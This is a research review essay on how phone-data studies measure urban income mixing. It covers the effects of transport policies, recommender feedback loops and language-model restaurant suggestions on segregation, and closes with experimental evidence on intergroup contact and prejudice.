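Massenkoff and Wilmers (*Rubbing Shoulders*, 2023) used phone data from December 2021 to July 2022 to study which American businesses bring income groups together. They divided neighborhoods into fifths by income, so with perfect mixing, 20% of the visitors around any person would come from each fifth. For residents of the richest fifth, 41% of the visitors around them came from that same fifth. Residents of the poorest fifth were also isolated, but less so, and only 11% of the visitors around them came from the richest fifth.

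Individual shops can be far more lopsided than that. A Whole Foods beside Golden Gate Park in San Francisco drew 62% of its visitors from the richest fifth and 3% from the poorest. At a Dollar General in Macon, Georgia, 40% of visitors came from the poorest fifth.

Casual restaurant chains such as Olive Garden and Applebee's did more to mix classes than any other businesses. They also did more than public institutions like parks and schools, because they are affordable, there are many of them, and people of all incomes eat there. Dollar stores deepened isolation, and so did the pharmacy chain CVS. People of all incomes shop at CVS, but they go to the branch in their own neighborhood. Chains were also more mixed than independent businesses, yet some cities restrict them, partly to slow gentrification.

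Massenkoff and Wilmers estimated that class isolation would barely change if every class visited the same mix of museums, libraries, fast-food restaurants and other kinds of business. People's tendency to stay near home accounted for about a third of isolation, and distance and the choice of brand together accounted for about half the isolation of the rich. The journal version, *Rubbing shoulders* (2025), similarly attributes most class isolation to residential segregation and to differences between firms.

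Applebee's mixes classes by offering something acceptable to nearly everybody at a moderate price, which doesn't fit the idea that a good public place is distinctive and local. A recommender that got better at finding each family the restaurant it would like best would compete with restaurants like Applebee's, though how recommenders actually affect mixing is a separate question.

### Long trips and shared trains

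The newest studies extend beyond the United States. Renninger, Kotov and Cabrera (2026), in *The scales of urban mobility shape socioeconomic mixing*, used May and June 2024 data from about 20 million phones in 226 urban areas of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They fitted three typical trip lengths to each neighborhood, roughly corresponding to errands near home, trips to places like shopping districts, and longer journeys such as commutes. In the nine cities where they studied mixing, the longer journeys made up 33% of travel but produced 42% of encounters between socioeconomic groups.

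The researchers also simulated replacing the long trips with shorter ones. Mixing fell by 8 to 14%, depending on the city, when the replacements were medium-length, and by 25 to 36% when they were short. This bears on Davutoğlu's examples of people who order online instead of going out. Convenience can reduce mixing by keeping people near home, even if the software treats everyone identically.

In another simulation, people took trips of the same length as before but to random destinations, and mixing rose by 19 to 47%. So people already choose less mixed places than they would visit by chance, though not necessarily to avoid anyone. Work, prices and habit could produce the same result.

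*Urban transport systems shape experiences of social segregation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used phone data from 11 million people in Beijing in June 2023 to estimate who travels with whom. It scored each form of transport, with higher numbers meaning more mixing between income groups. Rail scored 0.91, buses 0.73, private cars 0.71, and walking and cycling 0.49. All forms of transport were most mixed around midday, when people travel in many directions. During rush hour, income groups tended to travel separately between their own neighborhoods and workplaces.

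The score for cars is hard to take at face value because Yang and colleagues counted drivers as sharing a space if they were in the same square kilometer during the same hour, and people in separate cars have very little chance to talk. Rail passengers had to be on the same stretch of line in the same hour, which doesn't guarantee the same train but is much closer to sharing a place.

*Latent patterns of urban mixing in mobility analysis across five global cities* (Fan, Loo and colleagues, 2026) uses an older kind of data, travel surveys in which more than 200,000 residents of Boston, Chicago, Hong Kong, London and São Paulo reported their trips and household income. The kinds of places around people's destinations accounted for 50 to 69% of its model's power to predict mixing. Personal characteristics such as income and age accounted for at most 12.5%, the figure for Chicago.

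Even so, the income groups went to different places. A model trained on one income group's movements predicted those of other groups less well, and its accuracy fell as the income gap widened. This was true even in London and Hong Kong, where rich and poor had similar mixing scores. The paper adds better income data and more countries, but its surveys date from 2011 to 2018, so it offers little evidence about 2026.

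### What the scores miss

Most of these studies guess a person's income from their neighborhood, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Fan and colleagues had reported incomes, so they could check. When they replaced each person's reported income with the neighborhood median, measured mixing fell by 16%. This suggests that the phone studies overstate how segregated cities are.

Massenkoff and Wilmers expect the opposite. They argue that a shop that attracts rich people will also attract the richer residents of poor neighborhoods. These residents are wrongly counted as poor in the data, so the shop looks more mixed than it is. Fan and colleagues' test is more direct, but their surveys cover one weekday per person and treat an area about a kilometer across as a single place. Both biases may well exist, and which is larger may depend on the city.

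Location is also approximate, and larger areas look more mixed. If a whole city counted as one place, anyone who left the house would be exposed to the whole city. Fan and colleagues found that mixing rose as they enlarged the areas they used, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different studies.

The samples also leave people out. Moro and colleagues excluded people without a stable home, and their method of finding homes fails for people who work at night. These studies measure income, race or, in some cases, country of birth, but critics also care about other divisions, such as religion, which phone records of this kind don't show. A city could be well mixed by income while its religious groups hardly meet.

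The scores also don't show why people meet few members of another group. The groups may live far apart, or people may be avoiding the other group. *Deconstructing Mobility Segregation* (2025), a study of New York during the pandemic, points out that existing measures struggle to separate these two causes. Software would probably make more difference when the cause is distance, because it can suggest a place across town to somebody who has never heard of it. It would have a harder time with somebody who knows about the place and stays away.

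The most serious gap is between co-presence and interaction. Athey and colleagues' method counts a restaurant customer as equally exposed to the cook and to the friend across the table. Massenkoff and Wilmers give a rough way to estimate interaction from co-presence. If people speak to 2% of the visitors at the places they go, and half of those visitors belong to some other group, the chance that a given visitor is both from that group and someone they speak to is about 1%. The 2% is only an illustration, and phone data cannot provide the real figure.

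Even when people interact, they may not be equals. In Northeastern University's *Researcher investigates how people get into the urban mix* (2026), Lily Song, who studies race and social justice in the built environment, gives the example of a minimum-wage barista serving expensive coffee to wealthy customers. A study using phone location data would count that café as well mixed, but it doesn't meet Allport's condition that people need equal status for contact to reduce prejudice.

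Co-presence is still worth measuring. Nilforoshan and colleagues found that their exposure measure predicted friendships in a separate dataset, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and Massenkoff and Wilmers found a similar link with Facebook friendships between classes. Some of this link must exist because factors such as housing and schools shape both where people go and whom they befriend. But correlations that high would be surprising if the measure captured only strangers passing in the street.

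### Whether mixing is falling

Researchers have no long, consistent record of experienced segregation. They have snapshots from 2017, 2021–22, 2023 and 2024, but these come from different countries and use different definitions of a place, a group and an encounter. Comparing their scores would mostly show how the methods differ.

The clearest evidence of a fall in the income diversity of encounters comes from the pandemic. Yabe and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral changes during the COVID-19 pandemic decreased income diversity of urban encounters*, followed more than a million phone users in Boston, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle for three years. Income diversity fell by 15 to 30% and was still low in late 2021, although people were moving around about as much as before the pandemic. They had become less willing to explore new places, which fits Moro and colleagues' finding that explorers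 are less segregated.

That fall had an obvious cause other than personalization. It also shows that total movement can recover while mixing does not, so a busy street is poor evidence that mixing is unchanged. It is unclear whether mixing has recovered since 2021. Renninger, O'Clery and Arcaute describe their four American patterns as persistent, which suggests that the geography of segregation is stable even if its level changes.

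Film records go back further than phone data. In *Exploring the social life of urban spaces through AI*, Salazar-Miranda and colleagues (2025) used computer vision to compare footage of four public spaces in Boston, New York and Philadelphia, filmed around 1980 and again around 2010. People walked 15% faster in the later films. About two-thirds were alone in both periods, but people met up and formed groups less often in the later one.

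Personalized apps of the current kind can't have caused this change, because the later footage ends in about 2010, before they were common. If street life was already declining, a further decline since then wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The films also don't show whether the people who stopped to talk came from different groups.

Tracking the trend from now on may be difficult. In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) report that Cuebiq, which supplied Moro and colleagues' data, covered substantially fewer phones in 2025 than in earlier years. Joseph and Gibbs's team had to switch to Placer.ai for their most recent data.

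### What changes the score

Shopping centers can mix income groups if they are within easy reach of both richer and poorer neighborhoods, as malls such as Cross Creek are in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Nilforoshan and colleagues assigned everyone to the commercial center nearest their home and measured how economically diverse each center's group was. The ten metropolitan areas with the most diverse groups were 53% less segregated than the ten with the least diverse. More than half of all exposures in their data took place within a kilometer of a commercial center, though such areas make up only 2.5% of the land.

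A new hub could also reduce mixing. When Renninger, Kotov and Cabrera simulated sending people's long trips to the existing secondary centers of European cities, mixing fell below the level on ordinary medium-length trips. Those centers tend to be in wealthier districts, and the simulated residents kept returning to the same few. So whether new hubs help depends on where they are built and who can afford to use them.

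Public transport generally goes with more mixing, though it is hard to tell how much of this it causes. In *Where Diverse Populations Gather*, Liao (2026) studied about 330,000 venues in nine Swedish and three American cities, measuring diversity by the birth background of visitors' home neighborhoods. Venues that a more diverse population could reach by public transport within 45 minutes tended to have more diverse visitors. After Liao accounted for factors such as the surrounding population and the distance to the center, this link remained only in the largest cities. Fan and colleagues found that people who used public transport more experienced more mixing in all five cities they studied, partly because it took them to areas with more going on.

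Joseph and colleagues come closer to measuring cause and effect, because they studied what happened when cities changed the price of travel. For each affected area, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other areas that had followed the same trend beforehand, and measured how far the affected area then diverged from it. They chose comparison areas that exchanged few visitors with the affected ones, because a policy that changes where people go also changes visits to nearby areas, which makes those areas bad controls.

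Boston made its Route 28 bus free in August 2021. Over the next six months, visits to shops, restaurants and other venues by people living in the connected parts of the city were about 16% higher than they otherwise would have been. The increase was 23% in the poorest quartile of neighborhoods, and there was no detectable change among richer residents. Residents also went to about 11% more distinct places.

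That is a large effect for one bus route. Boston was reopening after the pandemic at the time, and raw visits rose by about 46% in the affected areas and 39% in the comparison areas, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the synthetic control captures the recovery. If the estimate is right, free buses led poorer residents to visit a wider variety of places, which is associated with lower segregation. However, the additional places may not be more socially mixed. A poorer resident who uses the free bus to visit four discount stores instead of two benefits without necessarily mixing more with other income groups.

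Since January 2025, New York has charged most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. Joseph and colleagues found no significant change in total visits to the zone in data running to July 2025. Visits from the poorest quartile of neighborhoods fell by 4.3%, while visits from the richer half did not change, and experienced segregation among visitors rose by 4.2%. They repeated the analysis 100 times on untolled areas, as if those areas had introduced a charge, and never found a change as large.

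A 4.2% rise would move a score of 0.30 to about 0.31, so the zone became only slightly less mixed. A conventional evaluation that counted visitors would have missed the change. Nobody designed the toll to sort people by income, but it changed the mix of visitors, probably because a $9 charge deters some drivers more than others.

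## Apps that recommend where to go

Ask Maps, the conversational search feature in Google Maps, is a location-based recommender, software that ranks nearby places for a user, usually by learning from past visits. Google launched it in the United States and India in March 2026. By November it was expanding to 30 European countries, according to Euronews' *Google’s Ask Maps travel planner expands to 30 European countries* (2026). Recommenders are relevant to the second step of the critics' argument because they can change who goes where.

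### What Google has disclosed

In Google's launch example, a user asks for a cosy place to meet friends after work, and Ask Maps finds midway spots with vegan options because the user likes vegan restaurants. *Ask anything about any place on Maps with Gemini* (Ramani, 2026) gives an Indian example in which a visitor to Bengaluru asks only for highly rated restaurants and gets vegetarian suggestions.

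Diet in India varies with religion and caste, so an app that learns what people like to eat could send these groups to different restaurants without any record of who belongs to which. The effect here might be small, because a vegetarian would probably pick a vegetarian restaurant anyway.

According to a Google help page, Maps can personalize its AI answers using the user's searches and directions in Maps, past conversations with Ask Maps, saved lists, reviews and photos, activity in Google Search, and information from connected Google apps. This personalization is available only in some regions and only if the user has enabled personalized recommendations. TuttoAndroid's *Dagli ordini di cibo a Personal Intelligence* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google announced food ordering and Personal Intelligence for Ask Maps. Personal Intelligence is Google's feature for drawing on a user's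 other Google apps.

Google has not explained how Ask Maps turns this data into a short list of places. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ask Maps Updates* notes that the launch announcement gave no details about how the feature chooses or ranks businesses, and that executives declined to comment on possible advertising. For ordinary Maps searches, Google's *Fostering accountability* lists relevance, distance and prominence as the main factors.

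The missing explanation matters more for Ask Maps than it would for a conventional list. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication, Ask Maps filters businesses first and shows a smaller group, with a reason for each. Someone scrolling through a list of fifty restaurants can skip the top ten, but someone using Ask Maps can't choose a restaurant it doesn't show.

Outsiders therefore can't tell from Google's public explanations whether Ask Maps sends rich and poor users to different places. Researchers have tried to investigate the question by simulating their own recommenders and by questioning commercial language models.

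### A simulation of four cities

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated about three years of restaurant recommendations in the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago areas. They studied the feedback loop in which a company retrains a recommender on behavior that the recommender's own suggestions caused.

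The simulated residents were based on real people, whose phone records came from Cuebiq and covered October 2016 to March 2017. Moro and colleagues' study of American cities used data from the same supplier and period, and Esteban Moro worked on both studies. Weng and colleagues selected 4,000 people in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from each income quartile. All had at least 200 recorded visits, including visits to at least ten different food venues. As in the earlier study, each person was assigned the income of their neighborhood.

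Each resident kept the dates and durations of their real trips, and the simulation changed only where they went to eat. A food trip worked like this:

1. The simulation drew a travel distance from the distances that residents had really covered to reach venues that were new to them.
2. The recommender ranked the food venues within that distance of the resident's last stop, leaving out any that were full. A venue was full for the week once it had received 1.5 times as many visits from residents as in the corresponding real week.
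3. The resident chose one of the top 20, and venues with higher scores had a better chance.
4. At the end of each week, the researchers retrained the recommender on the residents' previous four months of visits, including the ones it had caused.

The distance and capacity limits make this simulation more realistic than simulations of films or songs, because a restaurant, unlike a streamed song, can run out of room. Sending one person to a restaurant also changes whom the other customers meet. The simulation therefore included everyone else in the phone data, about 65,000 to 291,000 people per area, as customers who made their actual visits regardless of the recommender.

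They compared four algorithms that differ in how much they rely on the user's own past:

- **UR-POI** ranks places the resident has already visited, by how often they went.
- **ItemKNN** ranks those places together with others that the same customers tend to visit.
- **UserKNN** finds the ten people with the most similar visits and ranks the places that they and the resident go to.
- **Markov** ignores personal history and ranks places by where everyone tends to go next from the same neighborhood and type of food venue.

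In Boston they also tried random choice and LightGCN, a neural network trained on which people visit which venues.

### More personal rankings, less mixing

The table shows Weng and colleagues' results for Boston over the last six months of the simulation. The segregation score is the one Moro and colleagues used, from 0 (evenly mixed) to 1, but here it covers only food venues.

| What the ranking uses | Accuracy | Segregation score | Venues with no simulated visitors |
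|---|---|---|---|
| Own past visits (UR-POI) | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Similar venues (ItemKNN) | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Similar people (UserKNN) | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Neural network (LightGCN) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18% |
| Everyone's next stop (Markov) | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| Random choice | – | 0.163 | 3% |
| Real visits, no simulation | – | 0.291 | – |

UR-POI was the most accurate algorithm and the only one that clearly increased segregation. It raised the segregation score from 0.291 to 0.353 in Boston, and by 15 to 21% across the four areas. ItemKNN left segregation about the same, and the others reduced it. The four main algorithms ranked in the same order in every area, and in Boston the order also held for visits to parks and other outdoor venues.

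UR-POI increases segregation because it sends people back to places they already know. Suppose a resident has been to three restaurants within reach five, three and two times in the past four months. The simulation rescales these counts to scores of 1, one third and 0. The resident chooses in proportion to the scores, so the chances are 75%, 25% and zero. After a few months the third restaurant may disappear from the records that the algorithm trains on, and then UR-POI can't suggest it again.

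In the simulation, varying travel distances and full restaurants weaken this effect. Real people also get bored, so a rule that gives the least-visited place no chance of being chosen probably exaggerates how fast habits narrow. But Moro and colleagues found that narrower habits are associated with more segregation.

Retraining caused most of the increase. When UR-POI was trained only once, Boston's score rose only to about 0.307. A test in the first few weeks after a launch could therefore miss most of the effect.

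The poorest quartile was the most segregated group to begin with and became more so under UR-POI, with its score rising from 0.360 to 0.413 in Boston. Weng and colleagues stress this result because these people already had the fewest chances to meet other income groups. Their figures also show that the score rose slightly more for the richest quartile in all four areas, going from 0.256 to 0.322 in Boston. The algorithm therefore narrowed everyone's exposure without widening the gap between the poorest and the richest.

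### Mixed crowds and empty restaurants

UserKNN and Markov reduced segregation by sending people to the same places. Under these algorithms, the overlap between different people's visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times as high as in reality. So showing everybody the same ranking, which the Barcelona essay criticized, may bring groups together.

The drawback was that many restaurants had no customers. Under UserKNN, the worst of the four algorithms on this measure, 62 to 71% of food venues had no visits from simulated residents in the last months. Under ItemKNN, the best, the share was 21 to 41%. Retraining accounted for more than half of the loss under every algorithm, because a venue with no recent visits drops out of the recommendations and then has little chance of being visited.

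Weng and colleagues call this "venue disappearance", but the term overstates the effect. The venues lost only the simulated residents, who made up about a tenth or less of the people in the data, and the simulation let everyone else keep going there. A real restaurant that lost the same share of its customers might or might not stay open.

The losses fell mostly on quiet neighborhoods. In a neighborhood one standard deviation busier than average, a venue had about half the odds of losing all its simulated visitors. Venues in poorer neighborhoods were somewhat more likely to lose all of theirs, though this link was much weaker. If this happened in reality, fewer outsiders would have reason to visit those neighborhoods, which could reduce mixing there even as people met others with a wider range of incomes in the busy parts of town.

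In an earlier simulation, *The urban impact of AI* (2026), Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo retrained recommenders every week on check-ins from New York and Tokyo, and the feedback loop also concentrated visits on places that were already popular. People had posted the check-ins voluntarily, and these capture only a small share of real visits. The simulation also didn't limit how many customers a venue could take. Finding the same concentration with different data and a different design makes it more credible, although Mauro and Pappalardo worked on both studies. The earlier simulation didn't measure income segregation, so that finding rests on one study.

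### Why accuracy favors the segregating algorithm

Researchers usually judge a recommender by its offline accuracy, meaning how well it predicts visits that people made without its help. Weng and colleagues trained each algorithm on four months of real visits and tested it on the next two. Their measure, NDCG@20, gives a prediction 1 point if the place the person visited is first on the list, half a point if it is third, and nothing if it isn't in the top 20.

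Most people often eat where they have eaten before, so an algorithm that lists old favorites does well on this test. It would get no credit for suggesting a restaurant across town that the person would have loved but didn't go to because they had never heard of it. The test therefore rewards the repetition that keeps people among the same customers.

A company that chose among the four algorithms by offline accuracy alone would pick UR-POI in every city. ItemKNN is only 4 to 5% less accurate, and switching to it brings segregation back to roughly the real level and leaves far fewer restaurants empty.

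Companies probably don't rely on offline accuracy alone, since they can also run live experiments and count clicks or bookings. These experiments might favor familiar places less, because people who open an app for ideas won't be impressed by their usual café. But they still wouldn't detect segregation unless someone chose to measure it, because each user may be happy with a recommendation that makes the crowd as a whole less mixed.

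UR-POI lists only places the user has already been to, so it may be closer to a bookmark folder than a recommender. People may use Ask Maps largely to find somewhere new, and the algorithms in the study that suggest new places either matched the real level of segregation or reduced it. LightGCN, the most modern of them, reduced it by 23%. The results are therefore less alarming than the 15 to 21% figure suggests, but they still support the critics, because the more an algorithm relied on the user's own history, the less mixing it produced.

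### Promoting less popular places

Weng and colleagues also tested tail-boost, a correction that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. Each venue's new score is a weighted average of the algorithm's score and a bonus that is larger for less popular venues. The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the past four months. Before rescaling, a venue with ten recent visitors gets 28% of the bonus of a venue with none, and a venue with a hundred gets 15%.

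Suppose a user's favorite restaurant has an algorithm score of 1 and no bonus, while a little-known place has a score of 0.5 and the full bonus of 1. If the bonus has a weight of 0.3 and the algorithm score a weight of 0.7, the favorite ranks higher, with 0.70 to the little-known place's 0.65. If the bonus weight rises to 0.4 and the score weight falls to 0.6, the little-known place ranks higher, with 0.70 to 0.60.

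For each algorithm, the researchers looked for the strongest weight tested in Boston that reduced its offline accuracy by no more than 15%. At those weights, the share of restaurants left empty fell by 54 to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Segregation fell by 14% under ItemKNN, 7% under UR-POI and 4% under UserKNN, but rose by 1% under Markov.

The correction helped restaurants much more than it helped mixing. With it, UR-POI still left people 13% more segregated than their real visits did, down from 21%. A platform that wanted more mixing would do better to change the algorithm first. ItemKNN with the correction would bring segregation about a sixth below the real level, but its accuracy would be about a sixth lower than UR-POI's.

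Weng and colleagues also checked whether the correction sends people to venues where they may feel out of place. Their measure, comfortableness, is the share of a person's venues where people from the same income quartile account for at least half of the other visitors' time. At the chosen weights, comfortableness fell only under ItemKNN, by 7.9%, and segregation also fell the most under ItemKNN. More mixing may mean some loss of familiar company. The measure is also based on the assumption that people are comfortable with others of their own income, which the phone data can't confirm.

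A more personal version of the remedy barely worked. It promoted less popular places only as much as each person had favored them in the past. Across the settings tested, the number of empty restaurants fell by at most 9% and in one case rose slightly. Less popular places make up a small part of most people's past visits, so recommendations matched to those visits still mostly favor popular places.

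### Language models as restaurant guides

Ask Maps runs on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, but the simulation did not include a language model. Classic recommenders need a record of someone's visits, while a language model can guess a person's tastes from a description of who they are. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) measured this with five models from OpenAI, Meta and Google in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*.

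They wrote 320 user profiles, one for every combination of five income bands, eight age bands, two sexes and four kinds of residence, from local resident to tourist. For each of 304 neighborhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco, they gave the model a list of 100 real food venues and asked it to pick ten for each user. The list was the same for every profile in a neighborhood, so differences in the answers there came from the profile.

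Users earning more than $200,000 got suggestions for venues where a typical transaction cost 117% more than at the venues suggested to users earning under $25,000. The higher earners' venues also had 37% fewer visits, were farther from the center of the neighborhood and drew a wider mix of incomes. Tourists got pricier and more mixed places than locals with the same income, and women got slightly cheaper and more segregated places than men.

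Some of this is helpful, since a person on $20,000 a year may not want to see a $90 tasting menu. To separate affordability from stereotype, the researchers repeated the test with the same budget in every prompt, high enough to cover nearly all the venues. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences between groups remained significant. The places suggested to the richest profiles still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those suggested to the poorest, and the differences in income mix also persisted.

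This is the best evidence that a commercial AI product could steer poorer people toward less mixed places even when they don't ask for them. How often this happens depends on what information the system has about the user. Few people state their income, age and sex when asking where to eat, and without such details a model has no profile to act on. A service that draws on a user's search history and saved places may have enough data to infer them. The audit did not test models with access to such data, and its profiles did not include race or religion.

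The models also favored some venues regardless of the profile. When choosing from lists, they never suggested 41.5% of the listed venues to any of the 320 profiles, although random picks would have covered nearly all of them. Venues with many Yelp reviews were more likely to be suggested, and Yelp star ratings mattered far less. Without a list, the models failed to name 94% of real venues, and 31% of the names they gave matched no real venue. Newer models did better on both measures, but web search did not consistently help.

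The effect of these general tastes on mixing is unclear. The models slightly favored venues with more diverse customers, which would increase mixing. They also favored independent restaurants over chains. Chen and colleagues estimated that if a tenth of dining decisions followed the models, an average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and an average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. Massenkoff and Wilmers found chains to be more mixed, so this shift could reduce mixing. The direction of the effect may depend on whether the chains losing business are fast-food counters or places like Applebee's.

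### Places the assistants never mention

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) tested four AI assistants that can search the web (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity) against a nearly complete list of 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two tourist areas of Bali. The assistants answered 96 questions from invented users, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café or a backpacker on a budget. With repetitions, they gave 2,208 answers over seven days.

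The systems never recommended 85.6% of the venues, including 72.6% of those with at least 50 Google ratings. If the 9,791 recommendations had been random, only about 13% of venues would have received none. But many venues would not have suited any of the 96 requests, so random choice is a harsh comparison.

A venue was more likely to appear in an answer if it had its own website, many reviews, listed prices and mentions elsewhere on the web. Its star rating had no detectable effect on whether it appeared, but among the venues in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to be named first. The systems almost never invented a venue, but they recommended permanently closed ones 93 times.

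Norly, which funded and conducted the study, sells AI-visibility tools to restaurants, so it benefits from a finding that most restaurants are invisible to AI. But Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data and reported results that don't help sell those tools, such as no benefit from a listing in Foursquare's open database of places. The broad result also agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in American cities using different methods.

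The missing venues matter for encounters if they are the ones that some groups use. Pitenin checked for places missing from the census and found many tiny food stalls with little or no presence on Google, which the assistants never named. Visitors who rely on an assistant may therefore eat where other visitors eat. This is a guess, because the audit has no data on who the customers are. Tourists with guidebooks also ate together.

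Repeating a question to the same system often produced a substantially different set of venues, and the most recommended café received only 1.9% of all recommendations. This randomness may reduce segregation a little. In Weng and colleagues' simulation, random choice among reachable restaurants produced the lowest segregation and left almost no restaurants empty.

### From the simulation to real cities

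No field experiment on a real recommender seems to have measured how it affects who shares places with whom, so the case depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. In the main results, simulated residents follow the recommendations on every food trip. For Boston, the researchers also tested adoption rates of 25, 50 and 75%. The ranking of the algorithms stayed the same, but lower adoption should make the differences smaller, since more trips then follow people's real habits.

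The "real" visits used for comparison include some that recommenders had influenced, because Yelp and Google Maps were already popular in 2016. The simulation can therefore show how a new algorithm would change 2016 visiting patterns, but not how cities would look without any recommender.

Restaurants also take up a small part of most people's time. If someone spends 5% of their time out at food venues, the 0.062 rise that UR-POI caused in the score for those venues in Boston would raise their overall score by about 0.003. But people choose restaurants freely and often, so if software can change any part of daily mixing, it is probably this part.

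The study measured income but not race, religion or politics, and restaurants may divide people differently along those lines. Cuisine and dietary rules could separate religious groups with similar incomes, for instance, while a cheap food court might mix them. The simulation also shows only whether people are in the same place, not whether they talk or what they think of each other.

Evidence from real users shows that recommendations can influence what people do. Pitenin cites research finding that a half-star increase in a restaurant's displayed Yelp rating, caused only by rounding, made it 19 percentage points more likely to sell out its evening tables. Another study found that when an AI assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no earlier interest in it, the share searching for that brand rose by 4.3 percentage points. Neither study measured which groups of people responded.

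Weng and colleagues report that simulated recommenders can make each user's consumption more varied while making consumption across all users less varied. A randomized experiment on Spotify, the music service, found the reverse. Results for music may not apply to restaurants, but the experiment shows that simulations can get the direction of an effect wrong.

Google's staggered launch of Ask Maps could allow a better test. Researchers could measure how the mix of diners' incomes at restaurants changed after the feature arrived in a country, and compare that with the change in places that didn't have it yet. Joseph and colleagues studied free buses and road tolls this way. Researchers would need phone data that covers enough people and a way to tell how many diners used the feature. Google has that information and could run a proper experiment by varying the recommendations at random.

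### What European law requires

The European Commission designated Google Maps as a very large online platform in April 2023, according to a Google document about its audits. This puts it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

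Articles 34 and 35 also require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. According to KPMG, an accounting firm, formal requests for information under the Act have mostly concerned these risk assessments, followed by the rules on recommenders. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) divides the risks into 42 statements, under headings that include civic discourse, equality and non-discrimination, and consumers and business. The report covers the year to June 2025, before Ask Maps existed.

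Weng and colleagues suggest that their method fits these duties, because a platform could simulate the feedback loop before launching an algorithm and report segregation and empty venues alongside accuracy. It's unclear whether the law would require this. The Act's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse and people's well-being, and a regulator would have to argue that less social mixing in restaurants falls under one of them. Small restaurants' loss of customers might be easier to include, since EU law recognizes a freedom to conduct a business.

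The right to a version without profiling could increase mixing as a side effect. A recommender that has no data about the user must rely on distance and overall popularity, which makes it more like Markov than UR-POI. In the simulation, Markov produced less segregation but left many restaurants empty. In practice, the effect would depend on who opts out, and people who like their usual places have little reason to do so.

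## What experiments say about contact and prejudice

If software leads members of different groups to interact less, the damage to tolerance depends on how much those interactions would have reduced prejudice. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly by testing Allport's contact hypothesis. Over the past decade, economists and political scientists have run large experiments on it, and the best estimates of contact's effect on prejudice are now about a quarter of what psychologists reported in 2006.

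### Allport's conditions

Allport did not think that contact was good in itself, and he warned that it could backfire. He expected it to reduce prejudice under four conditions, which FORRT gives as follows:

- The groups have equal status, at least within the situation where they meet.
- They share a goal.
- They have to cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, laws or social norms support the contact.

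A ship's crew can meet all four. Passengers on a bus have roughly equal status, but they don't need one another's help to get home. (Hewstone's summary counts the chance to form close relationships among the four conditions. The researchers discussed here treat it as a later addition.)

Psychologists have proposed several ways contact might reduce prejudice. People may learn something that contradicts a stereotype. They may find that talking to a member of the other group is less awkward than they feared, and feel less anxious the next time. They may start to see things from the other person's side, or become friends. Allport's student Thomas Pettigrew added that people who behave politely toward a group for long enough may bring their opinions into line with their behavior, and that contact can make them question the norms of their own group. A chat at a bus stop could plausibly contradict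 a stereotype or ease someone's anxiety, but it will rarely start a friendship.

### From 515 studies to 27 experiments

For years the standard reference was *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants. On average, contact was associated with prejudice 0.43 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome typically varies between people. In social research, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small and 0.4 is substantial.

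Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that better attitudes typically extended from the people met to their whole group, that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential, and that the more rigorous studies found larger effects. These findings seemed to settle whether contact reduces prejudice, and textbooks began to present it as a proven remedy.

However, only about 5% of the studies were experiments. Most of the others resembled the sociologist Norman Brophy's survey of white American merchant seamen shortly after the Second World War, when crews had just become racially mixed. According to FORRT, seamen who had never sailed with a Black crewmate scored highest on Brophy's index of prejudice, and those who had done so on at least four voyages scored lowest. Birthplace and education made little difference. Working together may have made the sailors less prejudiced, but the most prejudiced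 sailors may also have avoided mixed ships.

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green addressed this problem in 2019 by reviewing only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The 27 studies they found had an average effect of 0.39, almost the same as before, so tolerant people choosing mixed settings didn't seem to explain the earlier result.

Two results weaken the agreement. Lowe (2025) points out in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* that the less precise studies in this set found larger effects. The average effect was also only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had published an analysis plan beforehand. Three studies are too few to prove much, but Pettigrew and Tropp had found larger effects in more rigorous studies. The review also found weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice than on prejudice against people with disabilities,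 and hardly any field experiments on racial or ethnic prejudice among adults.

### How missing results inflate an average

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than others. It can make a small effect look large when published results are averaged.

Suppose contact reduces prejudice by 0.1 standard deviations. A hundred research teams test this honestly, each on 100 people, half with contact and half without. Each team needs a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations for a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. About seven of the hundred teams will reach that threshold by luck, and their estimates will average about 0.48. If only those seven teams publish, the average published effect will be almost five times the true one.

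Publication bias is milder in practice because some teams publish disappointing results. If 20 of the other 93 teams also publish, the published average falls to about 0.18, still nearly twice the true effect.

The exaggeration is smaller in larger studies. If each team had tested 2,000 people, a difference of about 0.09 would be significant. About 61 of the teams would find a difference at least that large, and their average estimate would be about 0.13. Reviewers are therefore suspicious when small studies find bigger effects than large ones. The pattern can also arise without bias, since a small program may be better run than a large one.

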